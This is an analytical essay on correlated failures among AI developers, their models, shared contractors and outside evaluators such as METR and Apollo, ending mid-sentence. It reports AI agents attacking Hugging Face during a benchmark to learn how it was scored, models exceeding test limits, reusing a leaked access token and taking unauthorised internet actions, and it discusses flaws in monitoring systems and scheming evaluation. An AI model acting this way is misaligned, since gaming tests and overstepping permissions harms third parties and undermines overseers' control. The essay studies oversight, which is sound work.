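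Sharing a contractor makes it more likely that several developers will fail together, even if it doesn't make any one of them less safe. Suppose a contractor has a 10% chance each year of making a serious configuration error that affects all its clients. If four developers share one contractor, there is a 10% chance that all four are affected. If they use four separate contractors with the same error rate, the average number of affected developers is unchanged, but the chance that all four are affected falls to 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one is affected rises to 34%, so accidents are more frequent, but some developers nearly always still have working tests.

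Outsiders could not easily tell how far the problem had spread. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the contractor would not say whether other clients were affected. According to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*, the contractor had told all the relevant laboratories by the end of July, but Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. Anyone comparing the developers' public records in August could have wrongly concluded that Google had avoided the fault.

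### Shared benchmarks and evaluators

Developers also use some of the same tests, such as CyberGym, a benchmark of how well models find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's models were taking it when they attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had used it to assess Claude Mythos 5. If a benchmark leaves out an important skill, every firm that relies on it may underestimate the same danger, and agreement between their scores would be falsely reassuring.

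An outside evaluator can be a common cause too. In late July AISI, the British government's evaluator, tested models from OpenAI and another laboratory in a simulated network, with internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had not explicitly told the models how they were allowed to use the internet, and it thinks this may have contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during AISI's testing.

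This fault differed from Irregular's because AISI had meant to provide the connection. But one set of instructions again affected models from more than one developer. In one of the two OpenAI events, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other laboratory's model had left in public view, so the two separately developed models did not act fully independently.

### How often different firms' models make the same mistake

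Researchers can observe far more errors by models than by safety teams. The largest study of shared errors among models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

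| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, observed | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

This matters when checking relies on a rival doing the same job and getting a conflicting answer. When two models are both wrong but give different answers, the conflict shows that something needs attention. On Helm, that would happen in about 40% of joint errors, compared with 67% if the models chose wrong answers at random. However, some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others. If most people who misunderstand a question would pick option B, two models that make the same natural mistake will agree more than a third of the time without copying each other.

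Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes a pair of models agree on errors. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13, even when they came from different companies. This counts against expecting safety from several leading developers, because the leaders are the firms with accurate models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most models are open, a shared company and a shared base architecture together added about 14 points, by contrast, and high accuracy in both models added 5.

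Some connections between developers may not be public. On Helm, one of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Models from different developers also make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been settled between 2019 and 2025. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. By the formula for averaged judgements, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters.

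Because the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and correct. The average correlation hardly changed. But part of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. If three forecasters correctly give each of a hundred events a 20% chance, their errors are identical on every question (0.2 when the event doesn't happen and −0.8 when it does), so the correlation is 1 even though none of them has made a mistake.

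That can't be the whole explanation, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. People on Metaculus also did much better, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. However, they could follow the news while a question was open, and the models saw only its title and background. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for correlations between human forecasters' errors, but that range comes from other research with different questions.

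Spiro suggests three common causes: overlapping training data, similar use of human feedback in training, and similar architecture. The study didn't test which was responsible. The models may have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, but that figure is based on only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in the questions settled later.

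Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, which used models from seven companies, was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

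Judges from different companies were almost as correlated as judges from the same company (0.39 compared with about 0.44). The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven counted as only 1.93 independent judges, so counting companies would have overestimated the panel's independence more than threefold.

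### Shared errors or hard questions?

These results all depend on what we assume independent models would do. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this assumption can determine the conclusion. Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study by Kim and colleagues, to which this criticism applies.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Two models each have a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 50% chance on a hard one, so each gets 70% right overall. We observe that they are both right or both wrong on 70% of questions. If we ignore difficulty, we expect independent models to be both right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for 58% agreement. If we account for difficulty, we expect 82% agreement on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, or 66% overall.

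| Baseline for independence | Expected agreement | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Every question is equally hard | 58% | 12 points |
| Easy and hard questions are separate | 66% | 4 points |

Allowing for difficulty removes two-thirds of the apparent excess. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software.

Jo and colleagues applied the same idea to the two leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

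Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly the answer depends on ability, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They then measured how correlated the models' remaining errors were. When they let d vary between questions, the correlations became much weaker, and some that had been strongly positive became slightly negative.

But nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a model, so the method estimates difficulty from how many models get the question wrong. This can hide the correlation it is meant to detect. If ten models all learned the same error from one textbook, the method will rate the question as hard. An eleventh model that learned from a different textbook would show that it wasn't. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models looked almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their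 design and training. The correlation between them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent. In an extreme case, an analyst could create a category called "questions that these models all miss", which would leave no excess agreement to explain. They therefore recommend choosing the baseline from a theory of what should count as ordinary agreement, then checking whether other reasonable baselines give the same result.

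The evidence from the leaderboards is mixed. The Helm results could mean either that the models are independent or that the sample is too uniform to show that they aren't. The Hugging Face data, which by then covered 451 mostly open models, still showed some shared structure. The models fell into two clusters, which matched who had made them more closely than which subjects they were good at.

Kohli's results are harder to explain by difficulty alone, because they include a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from models, which is how much people disagreed about each item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, but it fell to 0.06 when each judge's errors were shuffled among items with similar levels of human disagreement. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine model judges counted as only 2.67 independent ones. Most people did not find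 these items difficult, which suggests that the models' shared errors come from something the models have in common. Kohli also estimated that ten human judges would count as four to six independent ones, assuming the human judges were interchangeable.

The dispute over baselines may not matter much to someone who relies on several models to catch errors. In the worked example, both models are wrong on 15% of questions, whether the cause is difficulty or shared training. The cause matters when we decide what to do about those errors. Another developer won't help if a question is hard for any conceivable model, but one with different training data might help if the models have all learned the same mistake.

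### From the models to their developers

Correlated model errors, even if measured perfectly, are only indirect evidence about the judgement of the people who build the models. Anthropic and Google can make opposite decisions about a launch even when Claude and Gemini misread the same sentence, and two firms with very different models could make the same careless assumption about a test machine. These studies also used models that are now well behind the frontier. Expecting today's models to be just as correlated is an extrapolation, though the link between accuracy and shared errors gives some reason for it.

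The evidence is more direct when developers use models to do the checking. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. If two developers each use their own model to look for trouble, and the models tend to miss the same signs, both reviews could miss the same problem even if the staff never speak to one another.

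The accidents at Irregular's clients are better evidence about the organisations themselves, because they show that separate ownership did not give these firms separate safety tests. But they concern one contractor and one kind of test, and they don't show how often the developers' staff would make the same mistake without a common supplier. A direct experiment would be to give safety staff at several developers the same test plans with planted faults and record which faults each group missed. Firm-wide causes (f) would be the larger problem if the misses overlapped more within firms than between them, and industry-wide causes (a) would be if they overlapped just as much between firms.

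### Developers outside the leading group

Kohli's panel gives little evidence that models from Chinese and European developers make different mistakes, even though the developers have different staff, customers and governments. The errors of China's DeepSeek-V3 and France's Mistral Large 3 had a correlation of 0.56, the third highest of the 36 pairs. These two judges' errors also had the most in common with the rest of the panel's, and the panel's measured independence was very slightly higher without them.

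Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, another Chinese model, was the most accurate judge on the main set of sentences, and the panel did worse without it. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), added the most to the effective number. A developer's country was therefore a poor guide to what its model added to this panel.

One reason a follower might repeat a leader's errors is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI, a competitor, has accused DeepSeek of using distillation to improve its own models, according to RTTNews. Even if this is true, distillation wouldn't make the two companies' models identical. Suppose a leader and a follower would each get 10% of questions wrong if they worked independently, but the follower copies the leader's answers to 30% of the questions. The follower would then repeat 37% of the leader's errors, compared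 with 10% if it had copied nothing, and would get the other 63% right.

Many open-weight models are also variations on a few base models, which helps explain why a shared architecture mattered so much in the Hugging Face data. But those data were varied enough for Jo and colleagues to detect shared structure that they could neither confirm nor rule out among the mostly proprietary models on Helm. Open-weight developers thus both reproduce existing methods and provide some of the comparisons researchers need to detect copying.

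Open-weight models also make checking easier. Kim and colleagues could compare the architectures of the models on Hugging Face because the developers had published that information, but they often lacked it for proprietary models. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's permission. This removes much of the access problem, though not for versions the developer keeps to itself.

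Universities mainly contribute ways of checking models. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, working with others, carried out both the leaderboard study and the reanalysis that challenged it. They could check whether several existing models had made the same mistake without training a frontier model themselves, and they had no competing model to sell.

We could start checking whether a new developer adds a different method by looking at the errors that existing developers all make. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 items. A tenth judge that got twenty of those right would be a more useful addition than one that was more accurate overall but missed the same 51.

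## Can outside evaluators supply the independence that internal teams lack?

A developer can ask somebody else to look for its mistakes before a competitor finds them. It might set up an internal audit office, whose staff check whether the firm's controls work and report to the board of directors instead of to the managers they examine. It might hire a contractor, as Anthropic and others hired Irregular. Or it might let in an *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside the firm with access close to an employee's. The table compares these arrangements with a check by a rival developer.

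| Checker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who can halt work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit office | The firm | The board | The firm | The board, or the office if the board gives it a veto |
| Contractor | The firm | Managers, by contract | Usually the contractor, with the firm's consent | Managers |
| Embedded evaluator | Donors or the firm | Managers, by agreement | The evaluator, after the firm's redactions | Managers |
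| Rival developer | The rival | Nobody, if the model is public | The rival | Each firm, for its own models only |

An audit office can trace a warning from the tester who wrote it to the manager who ignored it, and it is the only one of the four that could plausibly block a launch. But the firm pays the office's staff and decides whether to make its findings public. A rival can freely publish findings about a released model but can't inspect an unreleased one. An embedded evaluator sees much of what employees see and can tell the public about it, but it depends on the firm to grant access and act on its findings.

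The value of an outside check also depends on how thorough it is. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At Level 1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and trust much of what the firm tells them. At Levels 2 and 3, they see progressively more private information and rely less on the firm's word. Level 4 auditing is continuous and should remain reliable even if the firm tries to deceive its auditors, which is roughly the assurance countries would need to verify a treaty. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of early 2026 at Level 1 and wanted the most advanced developers to reach Level 2 soon.

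### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An evaluator can examine the private evidence and tell the public what it implies.

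Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

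The other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the third of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

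The consultancy Accenture is also joining as an embedded evaluator, through its AI business Faculty. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Faculty will attack the models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended, though Anthropic and Accenture were still working out the details in September.

These terms came out of a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

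### OpenAI's pledge and its agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at the company too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months |
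| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside the firm |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four can see things that an ordinary outside tester can't. Apollo Research, for instance, will get unreleased models, training data and versions of models saved partway through training. It has argued that testing only the finished model won't be enough to show whether the model is scheming (pursuing aims that it hides from its developers). An evaluator who can follow the training may see how an unwanted behaviour began and how the developer responded to the first signs.

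But the evaluators have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

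Suppose three of the hundred people on a project know about a problem, and OpenAI approves twenty of the hundred. If it picks them at random, there is about a 49% chance that the list includes at least one of the three. The chance is lower if managers prefer people who seem unlikely to complain. Apollo can ask to speak to others, but it may not know whom to ask for.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers will at least know that something is missing, but they won't help if an employee decides not to mention a problem. That is a real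 possibility after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said the firm objected to their contact with outsiders.

One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. thezvi also thinks the agreements fall short, partly because none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

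OpenAI gives several reasons for the limits. It told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality. According to ITPro, the firm linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers had accepted independent assessment of their safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but Altman's own promise went further.

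The worry about secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator who works for several developers could carry information from one to another. But Anthropic has similar secrets and had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so confidentiality doesn't explain all the difference between the two firms. OpenAI's projects, with their fixed subjects and short terms, look more like Level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, while METR's position at Anthropic is probably nearer to Level 2. Neither is close to Level 4, since a firm that wanted to deceive its evaluators could still withhold some of the relevant records.

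### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack during the summer. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

They published their findings on 26 August. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack, and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, not to steal its answers. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how many agents took part and why, and no independent record to compare with OpenAI's technical report.

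In six days, three people reading for eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds for each of the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the resulting analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. These AI agents may also have shared some blind spots with OpenAI's own monitoring tools, because different firms' models often make the same mistakes.

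From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, carried out a separate review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the evaluators found several weaknesses that they hadn't known about and that OpenAI hadn't described publicly. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

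Here the outsiders helped to find faults as well as publicise them, although two researchers could do so only because OpenAI showed them its code and documents. OpenAI had someone accompany them and lent them devices that had to stay on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Outside evaluators' freedom to publish seems to have grown quickly in 2026. METR (2026) published its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the text. By November, Apollo could tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions.

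### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its other large investigation, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined private data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the firm's use of AI. The investigation took about 140 working days of staff time, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

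METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was uncertain.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other firms' models. This uncertainty would not have been visible from Anthropic's results alone.

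METR also disagreed with Anthropic's published account on two points. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

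Anthropic's staff may already have understood the pace of progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the firm's safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR probably contributed most by making these conclusions public and pointing out where the firm's own report gave a different impression. An internal team with the same data could have reached the same view, but it would have needed management's permission to publish it.

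METR could not show the public most of its reasons. It sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

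His second reason is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI development could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But withholding the details leaves readers relying on METR's judgement almost as much as they previously relied on Anthropic's. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A second evaluator with access to the full report could help more, since it could check the reasoning without making the details public.

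But this episode isn't a fair test of the October agreement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, which came from a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement. The October agreement allows only narrowly defined redactions. If Anthropic removes a similar share of the evidence from the first report under that agreement, its definition of "narrow" will look doubtful.

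### When two rivals tested each other

Developers have occasionally checked one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI described the exercise as the first of its kind.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models*, OpenAI's tests found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at correctly prioritizing conflicting instructions. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get them to break their safety rules. They often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them but made more things up.

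Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but it was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It saw some tendency to flatter users in every model it tested except o3, as Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports.

The published findings don't clearly show any fault that a rival found and the maker had missed. OpenAI knew that GPT-4o could flatter people, because it had withdrawn an update for that reason in April. Anthropic presumably knew that users could sometimes talk Claude out of its rules, although it might not have known how Claude compared with OpenAI's models on OpenAI's tests. To measure what a rival adds, each firm would have to list the known faults in its own models before seeing the other's results. The published findings don't include such lists.

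Each rival could also test only versions the other had already released, so neither could have prevented the other's launch mistakes. Even this limited cooperation was fragile. Earlier in August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a suspected breach of its terms of use.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an outside evaluator, later assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each firm gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning. METR said that no redactions had affected its conclusions except those noted in the report. Competitors would be unlikely to give one another that much access, so METR could compare systems that the firms could not.

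### Who chooses the evaluators

METR relies on donations, so it avoids the most obvious pressure on the Gujarat auditors, whose fees came from the plants they inspected. But the Gujarat experiment also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, and AI developers still choose their evaluators.

A firm that chooses its own evaluator can bias the result without putting any pressure on the evaluator. Suppose four honest evaluators differ only by chance in how severe they are, and the firm can predict which will be the most lenient and picks that one. If their verdicts follow a bell curve around the truth, the chosen evaluator's verdict will be about one standard deviation too favourable on average. A public body could remove this bias by assigning evaluators at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

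Some evaluators also have business ties to the firms they examine. Accenture has a separate partnership with Anthropic that will train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and give tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code to use. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so it may not welcome a finding that deters them. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the firm or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but the people who run its Claude business might.

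Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though investigating a possible buyer is still awkward. Goodfire's work also resembles a contractor's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Rules can deal with some personal conflicts. Apollo Research, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Close personal ties like those at METR are harder to regulate. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few qualified evaluators, because the field is small and many of its members have worked or studied together. Accenture could add evaluators who probably have fewer of these ties, but it has the commercial conflict instead.

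An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still fear losing access. If METR published something a developer thought unfair, the developer could decline to renew the agreement, and METR would find it hard to do the same work without that access. Fixed terms would help, particularly if they gave the evaluator the right to finish and publish an investigation even if the firm came to object to it.

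### One evaluator for every firm

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator that works with many developers can notice when one has an odd belief, because it has seen the others do things differently. Even its requests for information can help, as they did when Anthropic came across its fourth incident.

The two-level model gives a rough estimate of how much an outside evaluator helps. If the chance that all of one firm's teams share a blind spot (f) is 0.2, a firm with five internal teams misses about 24% of flaws. Adding an evaluator who can examine every flaw, and who misses 30% of them for reasons unrelated to the firm's, lowers the miss rate to about 7%. This is the same rate as in the earlier table for five separate firms that could all examine everything. If the evaluator's agreement with the firm covers only half the flaws, the rate is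 16%. These figures assume that the firm acts on what the evaluator finds.

An evaluator that has wide access and makes different errors from the developers could replace much of the checking that rival developers would do. But if it learned its methods from the developers, it would miss many of the same flaws, and the rate would stay closer to 24%.

A shared evaluator can also become a common cause of error. Suppose four developers have all missed the same flaw because they use the same faulty test. If each firm has its own evaluator, and each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of missing the flaw, all four will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If one evaluator checks all four firms using the same method, the chance that nobody finds the flaw could be as high as 30%. Sharing an evaluator does the most harm when the firms make the same mistake, and little harm when their mistakes already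 differ.

Outside evaluation can also cause accidents, as AISI's instructions to the models it was testing may have done. OpenAI notes that security tests sometimes deliberately weaken safeguards so that evaluators can measure what a model can do. A mistake in such a test can therefore do more harm than the same mistake by an ordinary customer.

Hiring more evaluators doesn't solve this if each one examines something different. OpenAI's four evaluators cover largely separate subjects, although Apollo and METR will both look at training. If Transluce misses a gap in OpenAI's behavioural tests, the other three may never look for it. A second evaluator who examined the same tests separately, with the same 30% chance of missing a gap, would cut the combined chance to 9%. Developers and funders have a reason to pay for that overlap even though it looks like duplicated work, especially if the second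 evaluator learned the field elsewhere.

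## When do more developers make harmful errors more likely?

Adding developers can make a harmful release more likely, because it takes only one developer to release a dangerous model. A second evaluator, by contrast, is useful because only one evaluator has to find a flaw. Suppose several developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 5% chance of judging its model safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. If all ten rely on the same judgement, the chance stays at 5%.

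So independent judgement helps a field notice dangers but makes it harder for every developer to hold back. If judgement is partly shared, the chance of a release falls in between. For example, it is about 21% if a mistake common to all ten developers accounts for three of the five percentage points.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, each of N people can take some action alone, and all of them want to take it only if it would benefit everyone. The action's true value is V, and each person's estimate is V plus an independent random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one person takes the action is

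1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is harmful (V = −1). One person would take it 16% of the time, but with four people there is about a 50% chance that somebody does. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the person with the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken. As people join, that estimate tends to move further above the truth, while the average of the estimates gets more accurate.

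Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly expecting little harm, and they became a notorious pest.

The unilateralist's curse matters most when one actor can do the full damage. If a faulty model harms only its own users, and ten firms share the market equally, each firm's mistake does a tenth of the damage that a sole firm's would, so the expected damage is the same as with one firm. But if a firm publishes an open-weight model that helps people make biological weapons, the damage doesn't depend on the firm's market share, and nobody can recall the copies.

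One remedy is for each actor to demand a larger margin of safety, because someone who is alone in wanting to go ahead has probably overestimated the benefits. In an example with normally distributed values and errors, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that a person deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1. AI developers would find this hard to apply, because a firm whose rivals haven't released something can't easily tell whether they thought it too dangerous or haven't managed to build it.

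The actors could also share their evidence or hold a vote. Critics reply that people who defied the majority have often done good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case at length. Bostrom and colleagues consider this objection and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access to them presumably disapproved. They suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

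Ellsberg's case differs from a product launch because he disclosed information that the public could use to judge its government. Similarly, if one developer publishes a fault its competitors would rather keep quiet, the public usually benefits. It might therefore be sensible to let any one participant issue a warning but require several to approve a launch.

### How many people should have to approve?

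In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of choosing projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, it goes ahead if any one of several decision-makers approves it. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), they extended the analysis to committees and asked how much agreement a committee should require.

Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

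| Approval needed | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two reviewers (hierarchy) | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two reviewers (polyarchy) | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three reviewers (committee) | 90% | 22% |

The best approval rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one project in ten is bad, requiring a second approval is worthwhile only when the harm from a bad launch is more than about seven times the benefit of a good one. Few ordinary software updates would meet that condition, but a model that could attack other companies might.

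Separate developers form a polyarchy for any product that all of them can build, because a plan that one firm rejects can go ahead at another. Each firm can still be a hierarchy internally. If three firms each require two internal approvals, 95% of good projects and 25% of bad ones get launched by at least one firm. If each requires three approvals, the figures fall to 88% and 8%. Together, the three stricter firms launch more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single firm that requires two approvals, but they need nine reviewers.

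More developers don't have to mean more harmful launches if each one reviews its plans more strictly as the field grows. But competition may push them to review their plans less strictly.

### Racing and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) models this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

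A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another.

Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

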